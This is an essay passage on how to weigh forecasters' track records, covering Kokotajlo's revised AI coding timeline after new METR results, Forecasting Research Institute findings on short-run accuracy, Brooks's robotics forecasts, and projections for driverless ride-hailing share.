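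New evidence can also outweigh a poor record. After a year in which AI progressed more slowly than in their scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland had new METR results to consider and moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change is reasonable if the new measurements are good, but forecasters who have just overestimated the pace should check them with particular care.

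Accuracy over a year or two is a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent relation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Brooks's record is likewise a reason to trust him somewhat about slow deployment, but not much about how good robot hands will be in 2036, because his forecasts about robot hands have rarely been tested.

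Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The share would have to double every year for six years. The unmet promises that executives at other companies made in 2017 are a reason to doubt this forecast. But Waymo has more than doubled its number of cities in 2026. Although that doesn't measure growth in trips, Waymo's recent expansion should count for more than those promises.
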